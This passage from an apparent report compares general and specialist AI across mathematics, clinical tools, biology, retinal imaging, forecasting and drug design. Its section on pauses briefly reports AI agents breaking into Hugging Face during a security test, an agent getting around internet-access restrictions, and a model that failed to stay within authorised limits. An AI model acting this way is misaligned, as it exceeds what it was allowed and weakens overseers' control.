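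Mathematicians interviewed for NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe the Navier–Stokes proof is technically correct. They also found its 166 pages very hard to learn from, and pointed out that people had been close to a solution. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* reports that the Clay Institute described the problem as "apparently" solved and still has to examine the proof.

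The October manuscripts are at an earlier stage of review. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of errors, Retraction Watch found, and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. Those 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but that figure is a poor guide to the final error rate, since few people can have read many of the papers. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* appears to be mistaken in saying that an independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group hasn't endorsed them, and the group itself said that taking part in the release was not validation.

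The claims about how the model worked are harder to check than the proofs. OpenAI told reporters that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent, but it hasn't published the prompts. In remarks to Scientific American quoted by Engadget, MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland said people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and repeat the results. Two of the best-known results, on the Riemann zeta function and the Hodge conjecture, did not follow the usual procedure.

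OpenAI calls the system a frontier model, but outsiders can't tell how much of its training was in mathematics, which makes it harder to decide whether its success counts as one for general models. If OpenAI trained it heavily on proofs, one could fairly call it a hybrid, but it would still be hard to credit the success to a specialist. No specialist prover seems to have produced anything on this scale, and that would remain true even if a large share of the 722 manuscripts were wrong.

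### Why mathematics suits general models

Nearly all of mathematics exists as text, so a language model can learn it from textbooks, papers and forum arguments, without data such as vibration recordings or tissue samples. Mathematicians also often borrow from other branches of mathematics, so a model that has read all of them may connect a question about fluids with a technique from geometry.

A computer can also check many of the answers. A developer gives a model a problem in Lean, lets it write thousands of attempts, discards those with an invalid step, and trains the model to produce more like the rest. The developer can repeat this without waiting for an experiment, whereas in drug discovery somebody may have to make a molecule and spend months testing it.

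Checking has limits, though. In February 2026 OpenAI tried one of its models on First Proof, a set of ten research problems from specialised fields, and acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without experts. Lean helps with the logic of an argument but can't guarantee that the formal statement means what its author intended. Suppose someone wants to prove that every bridge in a certain class is safe, but mistypes the definition so that no bridge belongs to the class. Lean will still accept a proof that they are all safe, because an empty class contains no unsafe bridges, so a person has to notice the mistake.

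Mathematics also has an economic advantage, because it shares skills with programming. Both require long chains of exact reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result, and a proof in Lean is itself code. Although few customers pay for theorems, they pay a great deal for software, and some of what a laboratory spends on programming seems to improve its models at mathematics too.

Investors were still funding specialist proof companies as general models began to catch up. Axiom Math announced funding of $64 million in the autumn of 2025, and Harmonic, whose system writes proofs in Lean, announced $120 million that November. These rounds came before the results of 2026, so they aren't good evidence of what investors think now. The companies may still have a market in checking software and chip designs, where customers want a guarantee of correctness more than originality. They can also build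 on general models, as many developers of provers already do.

### How profit makes general models uneven

A general model can serve every kind of work, but its maker has no reason to improve it equally for each. With its cuts in 2026, OpenAI moved people and chips towards programming, partly because Anthropic had won over developers with its programming tools. Axios described OpenAI as playing catch-up. Competition has therefore pushed both companies towards the same field.

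A second reason for laboratories to favour programming is that they do so much of it themselves. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to Infobae's account of the company's prospectus. Laboratories would benefit in a similar way from models that help with AI research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent $5 billion on research computing in 2024, so a model that made this research 10% more productive would have been worth nearly $500 million a year to the company, even if no customer had used it.

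Uneven spending can change which specialists a general model overtakes. In the earlier example, a laboratory spent $1 billion evenly across 100 domains, while a specialist company spent $50 million on one. Suppose the laboratory instead spends $400 million on programming and divides the rest equally among the other 99. Suppose 20% of the programming money carries over to mathematics but only 1% to bridge inspection, and 1% of the spending on each remaining domain carries over to both. All these figures are invented. The table gives the laboratory's effective spending in the two fields, in millions of dollars.

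| Field | Even spending | 40% spent on programming | Specialist company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 21.8 | 92.0 | 50 |
| Bridge inspection | 19.9 | 16.0 | 50 |

When the laboratory spends evenly across fields, the specialist is ahead in both mathematics and bridge inspection. If the laboratory shifts spending towards programming without changing its total budget, it passes the specialist in mathematics and falls slightly further behind in bridge inspection.

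Mathematics is therefore a weaker guide to other fields than it first appears, because it is close to the work that laboratories are paid to improve, is already in text, and has answers that are unusually easy to check. Law is also in text, but its answers are harder to check, and protein design differs from mathematics in both respects. A general model's success in mathematics is good reason to expect something similar in programming and parts of AI research, but much less reason to expect it in weather forecasting.

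### Whether pauses could let specialists arrive first

Safety concerns also began to slow the general laboratories in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security test. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI then announced a broader pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. A few days later, Reuters relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

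Most specialist models wouldn't face restraints like these. Laboratories paused because agents with tools and network access had done things nobody authorised, and a protein model can't break into another company's systems. A model specialised in hacking could face similar restraints.

Pauses of a few weeks are probably too short to change whether general or specialist AI comes first in many fields. In the earlier race between a laboratory whose budget tripled each year and a specialist company, the laboratory won by about ten and a half months. A two-week pause would have reduced that lead to ten months, while an eleven-month pause would have let the specialist win. A lasting restraint could have a much larger effect. In Gan's illustrative model, a common limit on research delayed broadly superhuman AI by 51 months, which could give many specialists time to reach their goals.

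The expectation of a delay might affect investment before any delay occurs. In the earlier example, investors wouldn't fund a $50 million specialist if they expected a general model to catch up in two years. They would fund it if they expected restraints to add another year, and the specialist may then arrive first even if the restraints never come.

Hybrids would gain less, because a company that adapts a general model has to wait for a new one along with everybody else. It could keep working with an older or open model, which might be enough where its own data matter most.

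Shelving a release also differs from pausing training, because the model already exists. OpenAI's mathematical results came from a system that no customer could use, so general AI had reached that level of ability before anyone outside the company could buy it. Holding back GPT-6.1 Astra likewise delays its use and revenue but does not change what the model can do. A hospital or an engineering firm could still get access to a specialist first, if one is on sale. But an unreleased model matters to the risk of losing control from the day it exists, and OpenAI found Astra's failings in its own tests.

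## Tests of general and specialist models on the same tasks

Researchers have also compared general and specialist AI by giving both the same questions, images or records and scoring the results. These tests are easy to misread because researchers use the word "general" for anything from GPT-5.5 to a small network trained on photographs of everyday objects.

### Early tests in finance and medicine

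In March 2023 the financial-data company Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters (internal settings). About half of its training text was financial, much of it from Bloomberg's own archives, and the rest was general. It beat several open general models on financial tests, but Bloomberg didn't compare it with GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. Other researchers later gave some of the same public tests to GPT-4, which had no special training in finance, and it matched or beat BloombergGPT on many of them.

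Training GPT-4 took very roughly a hundred times as much computing as training BloombergGPT, so the result doesn't show whether breadth or scale made the difference. Outsiders also couldn't run the tests that Bloomberg built from its private data, and its archives should have helped most on those tests.

Medicine had a similar episode that year. Harsha Nori and colleagues asked whether GPT-4 could match models specially tuned for medicine if they only changed how they asked it questions. Their method, Medprompt, combined three techniques, which *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* lists:

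1. For each new question, the program finds similar solved questions and shows them to the model as examples.
2. The examples include reasoning that the model wrote itself, and the model reasons in the same way before it answers.
3. The program asks the question several times with the answer options in a different order, and takes the most common answer.

With help that included solved questions, GPT-4 matched or exceeded specially tuned models on standard medical benchmarks. The questions were specialist material that someone had to supply, but using them cost far less than training a medical model. *OpenMedLM* later reported that prompting could also outperform fine-tuning for open models.

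Small tests could easily give the opposite result. In *GastroGPT*, a blinded panel of experts rated a language model customised for gastroenterology at 8.1 out of 10, compared with 7.0 for Claude, 5.7 for Google's Bard and 5.2 for GPT-4. The panel gave 2,240 ratings, but they covered only ten simulated cases. Claude's lead over GPT-4 was also larger than GastroGPT's lead over Claude, so the choice of general model mattered more than the specialisation.

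### Two studies of clinical tools with opposite results

By 2026, specialist medical AI had become a large business. OpenEvidence, whose language model is trained on medical literature, estimates that 40% of physicians use it. In June 2026, two studies compared OpenEvidence with frontier models and reached opposite conclusions.

*Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a test that Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone published in *Nature Medicine*. They compared two clinical reference tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. They first used 500 questions from two public benchmarks, with three AI models as judges. Peer reviewers objected that the general models had probably seen the benchmark answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on real physicians' queries. Three physicians from a panel of 12 scored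 each answer without knowing which system had written it.

The general models did better on all three sets. According to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, Gemini answered 97.4% of the licensing-exam questions correctly, compared with 89.6% for OpenEvidence and 88.4% for UpToDate. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations that OpenAI released, GPT scored 88.0% and OpenEvidence 62.6%.

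The contamination objection applies much less to the physicians' queries. Two outside experts told Spichak that these were the most convincing part of the study, though one of them, Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT, thought fluent, conversational answers might have helped the general models on them. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, claiming that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product and had been refused. Oermann said the researchers stood by the study and had disclosed their interests as the journal required.

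Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, found that OpenEvidence did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They had 149 physicians compare pairs of unlabelled answers to 620 questions, each in the physician's own specialty. The main measure was the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Physicians often saw no difference between answers. Comparing OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5 on accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 15%, and rated the two equal 40% of the time.

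This study has weaknesses of its own. The questions came from OpenEvidence's users, and OpenEvidence ran the survey and paid the physicians, although none of the researchers worked for it. Only 1.2% of the 12,000 physicians invited finished the survey. They took a median of about two minutes per comparison, a short time to judge two detailed answers on five criteria. Length also affected the ratings. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. But OpenEvidence, Claude and Gemini wrote answers of similar length, so length can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over those two.

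Each study probably favoured, to some extent, the system whose users supplied its questions, since Oermann's team took its real queries from a hospital's ChatGPT service. But Feng and colleagues also used 187 questions from HealthBench, and OpenEvidence was still ahead on these, though its accuracy score fell to +14.1. Oermann's team had found it far behind on the same benchmark.

The use of AI judges doesn't fully explain the conflict either. Feng and colleagues also gave their comparisons to three AI judges, whose choices of the best system generally matched the physicians', though GPT-5.5 showed a notable bias towards its own answers. The grading format is a more likely cause. Oermann's physicians scored one answer at a time against set criteria, while Feng's chose between two answers side by side. Scoring against a long list of criteria may favour answers that cover everything, while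 direct comparison may favour answers a doctor could use immediately. Nobody has yet graded the same answers both ways, so this remains a guess.

Neither study tested whether an AI system is superhuman, because no physician wrote competing answers. They measured which product doctors or benchmarks preferred.

### How much medical training helps

The largest general language models usually do better than medical ones in comparisons, but the medical models are often much smaller. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It warned against concluding that medical training doesn't work, because the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

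The one medical model that did well there was Google's MedGemma, adapted from the company's small general model Gemma 3. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, MedGemma beat much larger general models on medical images, although larger models often did better on other work. Its smallest version needed one five-hundredth as much computing as the competitor that needed the most. MedGemma also lost only a little of Gemma's general ability, although specialising a model sometimes makes it forget more.

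*Medmarks* (2026) tested 61 models, including a medical model and a general one of the same size, which allows a fairer comparison. Baichuan M3, built for medicine by a Chinese developer, and one version of Alibaba's general model Qwen3 both have 235 billion parameters. On medical questions with checkable answers, their win rates were almost equal, at 0.598 for Baichuan and 0.603 for Qwen3. On open-ended questions, Baichuan had a higher win rate than Qwen3, 0.568 to 0.516, but GPT-5.2 beat both with 0.639.

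*PsychiatryBench* found nearly the reverse. MedGemma averaged 78.5%, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 80.2%, and was strong at classifying disorders. But it scored 81.7% on treatment plans and 87.7% on sequences of related questions, where the best general models scored about 96%. So it isn't clear which medical skills gain most from specialist training.

Data from the place where a system will work can matter more than medical knowledge. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a model with 0.1 billion parameters, trained on one hospital's records, sorted patients' requests better than Qwen2.5, a general model with 7 billion. It also beat HuatuoGPT-II, a medical model, because the task depended on the hospital's administrative rules. The researchers acknowledged that the comparison was lopsided, since neither of the larger models had trained on those records. The comparison shows the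 value of the records, but a larger model trained on them might have done better.

A company can also build software around a general model instead of retraining it. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) cites an evaluation in which clinical systems built this way were modestly more accurate than the plain models but processed more than ten times as much text. Processing that additional text creates the extra inference cost in the break-even rule, and for routine questions this cost could easily outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

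### When a large model and a small one share their data

The best-known result in favour of general models comes from biology. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a report by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a language model with a trillion parameters and extra training in science. The laboratory compared it with a smaller specialist on 21 tasks involving DNA, RNA and proteins. Both were trained on the same underlying dataset, which *Biology-Instructions* (2024) introduced along with the specialist. The large model averaged 52.45 and the specialist 39.24. The widest gap was in protein fluorescence, a task that involves using a protein's amino acid sequence to predict how brightly it will glow. Intern-S1-Pro scored 78.14 and the specialist 2.57.

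The specialist's fluorescence score is suspiciously low. Researchers usually grade this task by rank correlation, on which zero means the predicted order is no better than random. If that is the measure here, the specialist had learned almost nothing about fluorescence. Models trained only on proteins had scored about 68 on a version of the task in TAPE, a benchmark from 2019, so a good specialist would probably have made the gap much smaller. Without fluorescence, Intern-S1-Pro's average lead falls from 13.2 points to 10.1. Its median lead across the 21 tasks is 7.3 points, and the specialist scored higher on four of them, including the recognition of RNA families (63.09 to 34.50).

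Size alone explains little of the result, and it seems to have helped only models trained on the relevant data. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 also has about a trillion parameters, but it averaged only 10.7 on the same benchmark, while GPT-5.2 scored 10.2 and Gemini 3 Pro 12.0. The small specialist scored more than three times as high as any of these frontier models, presumably because it had trained on the biological data and they hadn't.

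According to *Intern-S1-Pro*, the laboratory had also rewritten the data by turning tables into ordinary sentences, phrasing each instruction in dozens of ways and using a strong language model to write out the reasoning behind bare answers. The paper describes the core biological information as identical. But worked reasoning can teach a model a lot that a bare answer doesn't, so the two models' training data wasn't quite equivalent. The published comparison changes both the data and the model's size. Training the specialist on the rewritten data would show how much the rewriting mattered, and training the large model on the original data would show how much size did.

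The developers also worried about negative transfer between science and ordinary text. They put different instructions at the start of scientific and general examples so the model could learn to treat them separately. The result therefore gives some support for broad training, though the developers deliberately kept the subjects apart.

A model may score highly on these tasks without having learned the underlying biology. *Tool-Augmented On-Policy Distillation for LLM Domain Adaptation in Sequence-Based Omics Tasks* (2026) argues that training a model to turn a long sequence into a short answer encourages it to memorise the connection between them without learning the mechanism. Memorisation may be enough to label proteins like those in the training data, but it would be a poor basis for designing a new one.

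### What photographs teach a model about eyes

Medical images allow a more controlled test, because researchers can give several networks the same final training and vary only the earlier training. Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) did this for four kinds of retinal diagnosis in *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* They compared networks first trained on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, with RETFound, a specialist model first trained on retinal images, and with networks that had no earlier training. They then trained all of them on labelled retinal images for the diagnosis being tested.

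General pretraining equalled or beat specialist pretraining on three of the four tasks. The table gives validation accuracy for the three tasks with the clearest published figures. RETFound also had no advantage on the fourth task, glaucoma.

| Task | Images | Best general pretraining | Best RETFound | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight conditions in cross-sectional scans | 24,000 | 97.96% | 97.29% | General |
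| Diabetic macular edema (swelling of the central retina) | 2,264 | 99.24% | 99.06% | General, narrowly |
| Diabetic retinopathy (five grades of damage) | 143,669 | Lower | 71.15% | Specialist |

RETFound has 303 million parameters, while the best general networks on the first two tasks have about 28 million. Greater size therefore can't explain the general networks' success, though it might explain Intern-S1-Pro's.

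The margins are very small, though. Scores on the edema task move in steps of about 0.19 percentage points, which would be one image in a validation set of around 530, so the general network probably led by a single image. Isztl and colleagues also ran each network with only one random seed and reported its best accuracy at any point in training, which tends to overstate every model's accuracy. It is safer to treat the networks as about equal on the edema task than to call the general one better.

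The evidence that pretraining helps is much stronger. A small network called SwinV2 scored 99.24% on the edema task when pretrained on photographs and 78.99% when trained from scratch, though another network gained only about four percentage points from pretraining on the same task. This is positive transfer between seemingly unrelated subjects. A network can evidently learn about edges, textures and shapes from photographs of dogs and cars, and these features also matter in images of the eye.

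Specialist pretraining helped with retinopathy, where a model has to separate five grades of damage and some grades are rare. A network pretrained on ordinary photographs may learn too little about the small differences between grades. But the retinopathy task also had the most labelled images, and one example isn't enough to tell whether the difficulty of the task, the rarity of some grades or something else gave RETFound its advantage.

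### Forecasting with and without local history

*Assessing the Operational Viability of Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Soni, Das and Guduguntla, 2026) compared general and specialist programs that predict the next numbers in a series. The general programs, TimesFM and Chronos, had learned from many unrelated series and received no further training. The specialists learned from the dataset they had to forecast. One specialist, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and runs on an ordinary processor.

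The main measure is a forecast's error relative to that of a simple rule that repeats the last daily or weekly cycle, so lower scores are better. On energy data, a score of 1 means the forecast is roughly as inaccurate as assuming that today will be like yesterday. XGBoost scored 0.573, while the best general forecaster scored 1.046, slightly worse than the simple rule. The data came from only seven series about electricity transformers, so this isn't strong evidence about energy in general.

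Soni and colleagues think XGBoost did better because it had learned each transformer's normal behaviour from about two years of readings. An older version of TimesFM mistook a brief drop in one series for a lasting change.

General forecasters did better elsewhere. TimesFM 2.0 led on road traffic, with an error of 0.482 to XGBoost's 0.514, and on a mixed collection of 4,227 series Chronos nearly tied with a simple specialist, 1.212 to 1.211. The largest change between TimesFM versions was on exchange rates, where TimesFM 2.0 had the highest error of all seven systems, 12.374, and TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest, 2.167. Someone who tested only the older version would have concluded that general forecasters were very poor at finance.

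But the general forecasters' progress depends heavily on the measure used. XGBoost had the lowest error in all four datasets on both of the other measures that Soni and colleagues reported. Their traffic and energy data and the mixed collection are standard benchmarks that developers often include in training, and the researchers acknowledge that success on these may partly come from recalling familiar patterns.

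General forecasters have a clearer advantage where there is little or no history. In one example, both programs had only 48 hours of traffic data from a road sensor. XGBoost couldn't calculate the weekly patterns it relied on, while TimesFM detected the daily rush hours. A shop with 100,000 products might use a general forecaster for the many that sell rarely and train specialists for the few that bring in most of the money.

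Cost limits this approach, because XGBoost made about 9,300 forecasts a second while TimesFM 2.5 made 3.5 on more expensive hardware. The researchers suggest using general forecasters for only the most suitable 30% of series and specialists for the rest. In their calculation, this mixture had an error of 0.970, compared with 0.989 for general forecasters alone and 1.178 for specialists alone. However, they worked out the rule for choosing the series from the same data they tested it on, and they left XGBoost out of the calculation, so the gain may well be smaller in practice.

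### What "general" means in these tests

Only the clinical studies set commercial frontier models against specialist products. The other comparisons ask narrower questions.

| Study | "General" system | "Specialist" system | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oermann's team, in Spichak | Frontier models | Clinical reference tools | General ahead |
| Feng and colleagues | Frontier models | OpenEvidence | Specialist ahead |
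| *Intern-S1-Pro* | Very large language model with science training | Smaller language model with biology training | General ahead on 17 of 21 tasks |
| Isztl and colleagues | Small networks that first learned from photographs | Larger network that first learned from retinal images | General equal or ahead on 3 of 4 tasks |
| Soni and colleagues | Forecasters trained on many kinds of series | Forecasters trained on one dataset | Depends on dataset and measure |

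Intern-S1-Pro is a hybrid by this report's definitions, and so is the model it was compared with, another language model adapted to biology. Every retinal network was a specialist by the time researchers tested it, because it could only diagnose eye disease. TimesFM can forecast many things but can't do anything else. The retinal and forecasting results are good evidence about transfer, but they have very little to do with OpenAI's revenue.

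### What the designs leave out

Most of these studies compare finished systems, which differ in breadth, size, age and training data. That is reasonable for a hospital choosing a product today. Researchers would have to give a broad and a narrow system the same amount of computing and the same specialist data to learn whether breadth itself helps. They would also need to record when each system passed a fixed standard, and how much its developer had spent by then, to learn which kind reaches it first. None of these studies did that, and a single test can't show whether the lower-scoring system will catch up six months later.

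A second problem is that general models learn from much of the internet, so they may have seen the answers to public test questions. New or private questions reduce this risk but make the results harder for outsiders to check. Exams are also tidier than ordinary work. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes BRIDGE, an evaluation of 95 language models on 87 tasks drawn from real clinical data, in which even the strongest commercial models were unreliable.

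The most serious limitation of these tests for the wider question is that nearly all of them require only text, a label or a number as output. A chemistry benchmark in *Intern-S1-Pro* comes closest to an exception, because some of its questions involve predicting what a chemical reaction will produce, but the answers are already known. Hardly any tests compare a frontier model with a leading specialist at designing a molecule that works in the laboratory, laying out a chip that a factory could make, or predicting the state of the whole atmosphere ten days ahead. Words and labels are easy to score, and language models are built to produce them, so the available tests probably favour general models. The same caution applies to general models' success in mathematics, because a proof is also text.

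### Where the results agree

The most consistent finding is that a model's size doesn't help much unless it has relevant data. Frontier models averaged about 10 to 12 on the biology tasks, while a much smaller model that had trained on the data scored 39. The tiny hospital model and XGBoost's result on transformers fit this pattern. In subjects that people have written about at length, a general model has already trained on much of the relevant data, which would explain why frontier models do so well on medical exams.

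*Intern-S1-Pro* compares the model of that name with Gemini 3 Pro, which had no reported training on the laboratory's science datasets. Gemini 3 Pro won by 69.0 to 63.3 on questions about microscope images but lost by 12.0 to 52.5 on DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both benchmarks are about biology, but many papers and textbooks describe microscope images, while hardly anyone writes prose about raw protein sequences.

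Once a developer has the specialist data, starting from a broader model often helps, especially when the data are scarce. Pretraining on photographs raised the SwinV2 network's score by 20 points when it had only 2,264 images of edema to learn from, and TimesFM was most useful when a road sensor had almost no history. But this isn't a reliable rule, since Intern-S1-Pro lost on four biology tasks and RETFound led on retinopathy.

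The results conflict most where specialist and general models already have good data. OpenEvidence and the frontier models can all draw on the medical literature, and which one scores higher has so far depended on who asked the questions and how they graded the answers.

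## Drug discovery

Investors have put billions of dollars into specialist AI systems for designing molecules that work in the body, though few published tests require an AI system to do this. The best-funded system belongs to Isomorphic Labs, a London company that Alphabet founded in 2021 to turn Google DeepMind's protein research into medicines. The company raised $600 million in March 2025, $2.1 billion in May 2026 and $5 billion on November 17, 2026. MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026) puts the total at $7.7 billion.

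In the first nine months of 2026, OpenAI raised 220 times as much as Isomorphic did in its first round, and 17 times as much as Isomorphic did in all three of its rounds. Isomorphic's latest round is larger than what Mistral or Moonshot AI raised in the third quarter. Jensen (2026), in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise*, calls Isomorphic's two 2026 rounds the year's largest in biotechnology and notes that the second came during a selloff of technology stocks. Investors apparently didn't think the company's prospects depended on market sentiment toward the wider AI industry.

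### How one medicine can repay the whole effort

A general model needs many markets to recover its fixed cost, but a drug company can sometimes recover its fixed cost from one product. The drug company Takeda bought the rights to zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, while it was still in trials. Gardner (2026), in *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test*, values the drug at $4 billion.

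Isomorphic had 17 drug programmes in May 2026, according to *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* (Buntz, 2026). If each has a 10% chance of reaching the market, the company could expect 1.7 approved drugs. Each approved drug would have to be worth about $4.5 billion, close to the value of zasocitinib, to repay the $7.7 billion. If the programmes succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one approval is 83%. However, the 10% is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out the cost of later trials. All 17 programmes also rely on the same design system, so a flaw in it could cause many of them to fail together.

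Patents make this bet safer. A drug patent usually lasts 20 years from the date of filing, and during that time nobody else may sell the same molecule, however good their AI. The maker of a general model has no such protection, and an open model may match its product within months. If an open model matched Isomorphic's model next year, Isomorphic would still hold the patents on its molecules.

A patent covers a molecule, however, and a rival can design a different one for the same target. Zasocitinib blocks the protein TYK2, as does deucravacitinib, which Bristol Myers Squibb already sold as Sotyktu. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that in a trial of about 600 patients, 36.5% of those taking zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 13.9% of those taking deucravacitinib. So a company with a better design system can still take customers from a patented drug.

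Large drug companies pay some of the cost of design in return for rights to the results. Eli Lilly and Novartis both signed agreements with Isomorphic in January 2024. According to The Pharma Letter, Lilly paid $45 million upfront and could pay up to $1.7 billion more if its programmes reach agreed milestones. Novartis paid $37.5 million and could pay up to $1.2 billion more. Both would also pay royalties on sales. Novartis extended its agreement in February 2025 by up to three programmes, and Johnson & Johnson joined in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The $82.5 million paid at signing is less than 3% of what the first two agreements could bring in before royalties, and about 1% of what Isomorphic has raised from investors, who have so far taken nearly all of the risk.

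Other specialists have also raised money. Xaira Therapeutics started in April 2024 with more than $1 billion, and Chai Discovery, which makes models for designing antibodies, raised $130 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $1.3 billion. Insilico Medicine, which trades on the Hong Kong stock exchange, already makes a profit. Insilico Medicine (2026) reported revenue of about $106 million for the first half of 2026, nearly four times as much as a year earlier, and an adjusted net profit of more than $51 million. The revenue came from licences and joint projects with companies such as Lilly, Servier and Takeda, before regulators had approved any drug that Insilico designed. This income depends on a few large deals, so it could change a lot in the next half-year.

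### How AlphaFold 3 predicts a structure

Most drugs work by attaching to a protein and changing what it does. A chemist designing one wants to know the protein's shape, where a molecule could fit and how tightly it would hold. AlphaFold 2, which won the 2020 prediction contest, dealt with the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic released in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with drugs, DNA and other molecules. It works in roughly five steps:

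1. The user enters the amino acid sequence of each protein and the chemical structure of the drug.
2. The program searches databases for related proteins in other species. If two positions in the sequence tend to change together over evolution, they probably touch in the folded protein.
3. A network called the Pairformer fills in a table with an entry for every pair of units. In a protein a unit is an amino acid, and in a drug it is a single atom. The network checks the entries in threes, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A and C can't be far apart.
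4. A second network starts with all the atoms in random positions and moves them, a little at a time, into a plausible arrangement. Image generators turn random dots into a picture by the same method, called diffusion.
5. The program repeats this from other random starting points, estimates how likely each result is to be right, and ranks them.

This design fits the problem much better than a language model's does. In training, a network that moves atoms gets credit for placing them nearly right. A language model that writes out coordinates as digits gets no such credit in ordinary training, which treats every wrong digit as equally wrong. The table of pairs also lets the Pairformer keep track of distances, which a language model would have to work out from a long string of text. But the table takes a lot of computation, since a protein of 500 amino acids needs 250,000 entries, and a network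 that handles them well has little use outside molecules.

Good data are also scarce. Scientists have measured and published a little over 200,000 protein structures, a tiny number compared with the amount of text on the internet. Developers add to this supply by training new models on the predictions of older ones. The OpenDDE Project at Aureka AI Research did this for its open model OpenDDE, which broadly follows AlphaFold 3. *Folding, Reasoning, and Scaling with Open-source Drug Discovery Engine* reports that measured structures from the main public database made up 35% to 70% of the training examples, depending on the stage, and that most of the rest were predictions.

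A model trained on so few examples may memorise familiar structures without learning why molecules bind. Masters and colleagues tested this in 2025 by filling the binding sites of proteins so that a drug could no longer fit. Models of this type still placed the drug there, with high confidence. The fairest test therefore uses proteins and drugs unlike any in the training data, which are often the ones drug companies want to work on.

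### What Isomorphic claims for its own engine

In February, Isomorphic Labs (2026) described three main uses for the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine (IsoDDE), its successor to AlphaFold 3. Given only a protein's amino acid sequence, IsoDDE marks the pockets where a drug might attach. Given the drug as well, it predicts how the two fit together. It then estimates how strongly they bind, so chemists can rank hundreds of possible molecules before paying a laboratory to make any.

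Chemists already have a physics-based method for the last of these tasks, called free energy perturbation (FEP). *Evaluating the FEP+ protocol for predicting binding affinity of congeneric ligands* traces it to work by Zwanzig in 1954. FEP simulates the movement of atoms while gradually changing one drug into a similar one, and calculates how much the change strengthens or weakens binding. It is accurate but slow, and unlike IsoDDE, it normally needs a measured structure of the protein to start from.

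The table gives results from Isomorphic's technical report, as summarised in *Isomorphic Labs unveils IsoDDE, a unified AI drug design engine*. Boltz-2 is an open model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion. The binding scores are correlations with laboratory measurements, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

| Task | IsoDDE | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Placing a drug in the least familiar proteins | 50% | AlphaFold 3: 23.3% |
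| Placing a drug, FoldBench test set | 76.0% | AlphaFold 3: 64.9% |
| Fitting an antibody to its target, FoldBench | 75.6% | AlphaFold 3: 47.9% |
| The same, 334 new cases, high accuracy only | 39% | AlphaFold 3: 17%; Boltz-2: 2% |
| Binding strength, FEP+ 4 test set | 0.85 | Physics-based FEP+: 0.78 |
| Binding strength, OpenFE test set | 0.73 | Physics-based FEP+: 0.72 |
| Binding strength, CASP16 contest | 0.75 | Next best method: 0.65 |

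IsoDDE's advantage over AlphaFold 3 is large, especially for unfamiliar proteins, but its advantage over physics-based methods is less certain, being clear on one test set and negligible on the other. The CASP16 contest took place in 2024, so IsoDDE probably wasn't tested under the same blind conditions as the contestants. IsoDDE is also poor at finding pockets that stay hidden until a drug opens them. It scored 0.17 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.10 for an older program called P2Rank.

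The Pharma Letter points out that all these figures are the company's own and that nobody has independently replicated them. Isomorphic keeps IsoDDE private and has said very little about how it works. Outside scientists were still impressed. In Scientific American's *‘An AlphaFold 4’—scientists marvel at DeepMind drug spin-off’s exclusive new AI*, Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist at Columbia University who works on open versions of AlphaFold, called it "a major advance, on the scale of an AlphaFold4", but added that the details were unknown.

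If the results hold up, IsoDDE is superhuman at several of these tasks, because it beats the best earlier method. Beating that method is a modest standard for the hardest proteins, on which IsoDDE still fails half the time. The comparison includes no general model, but frontier models did badly on raw protein sequences in the Intern-S1-Pro tests, so they would be unlikely to do well here without a specialist program to call on.

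### Whether private data gave Isomorphic its lead

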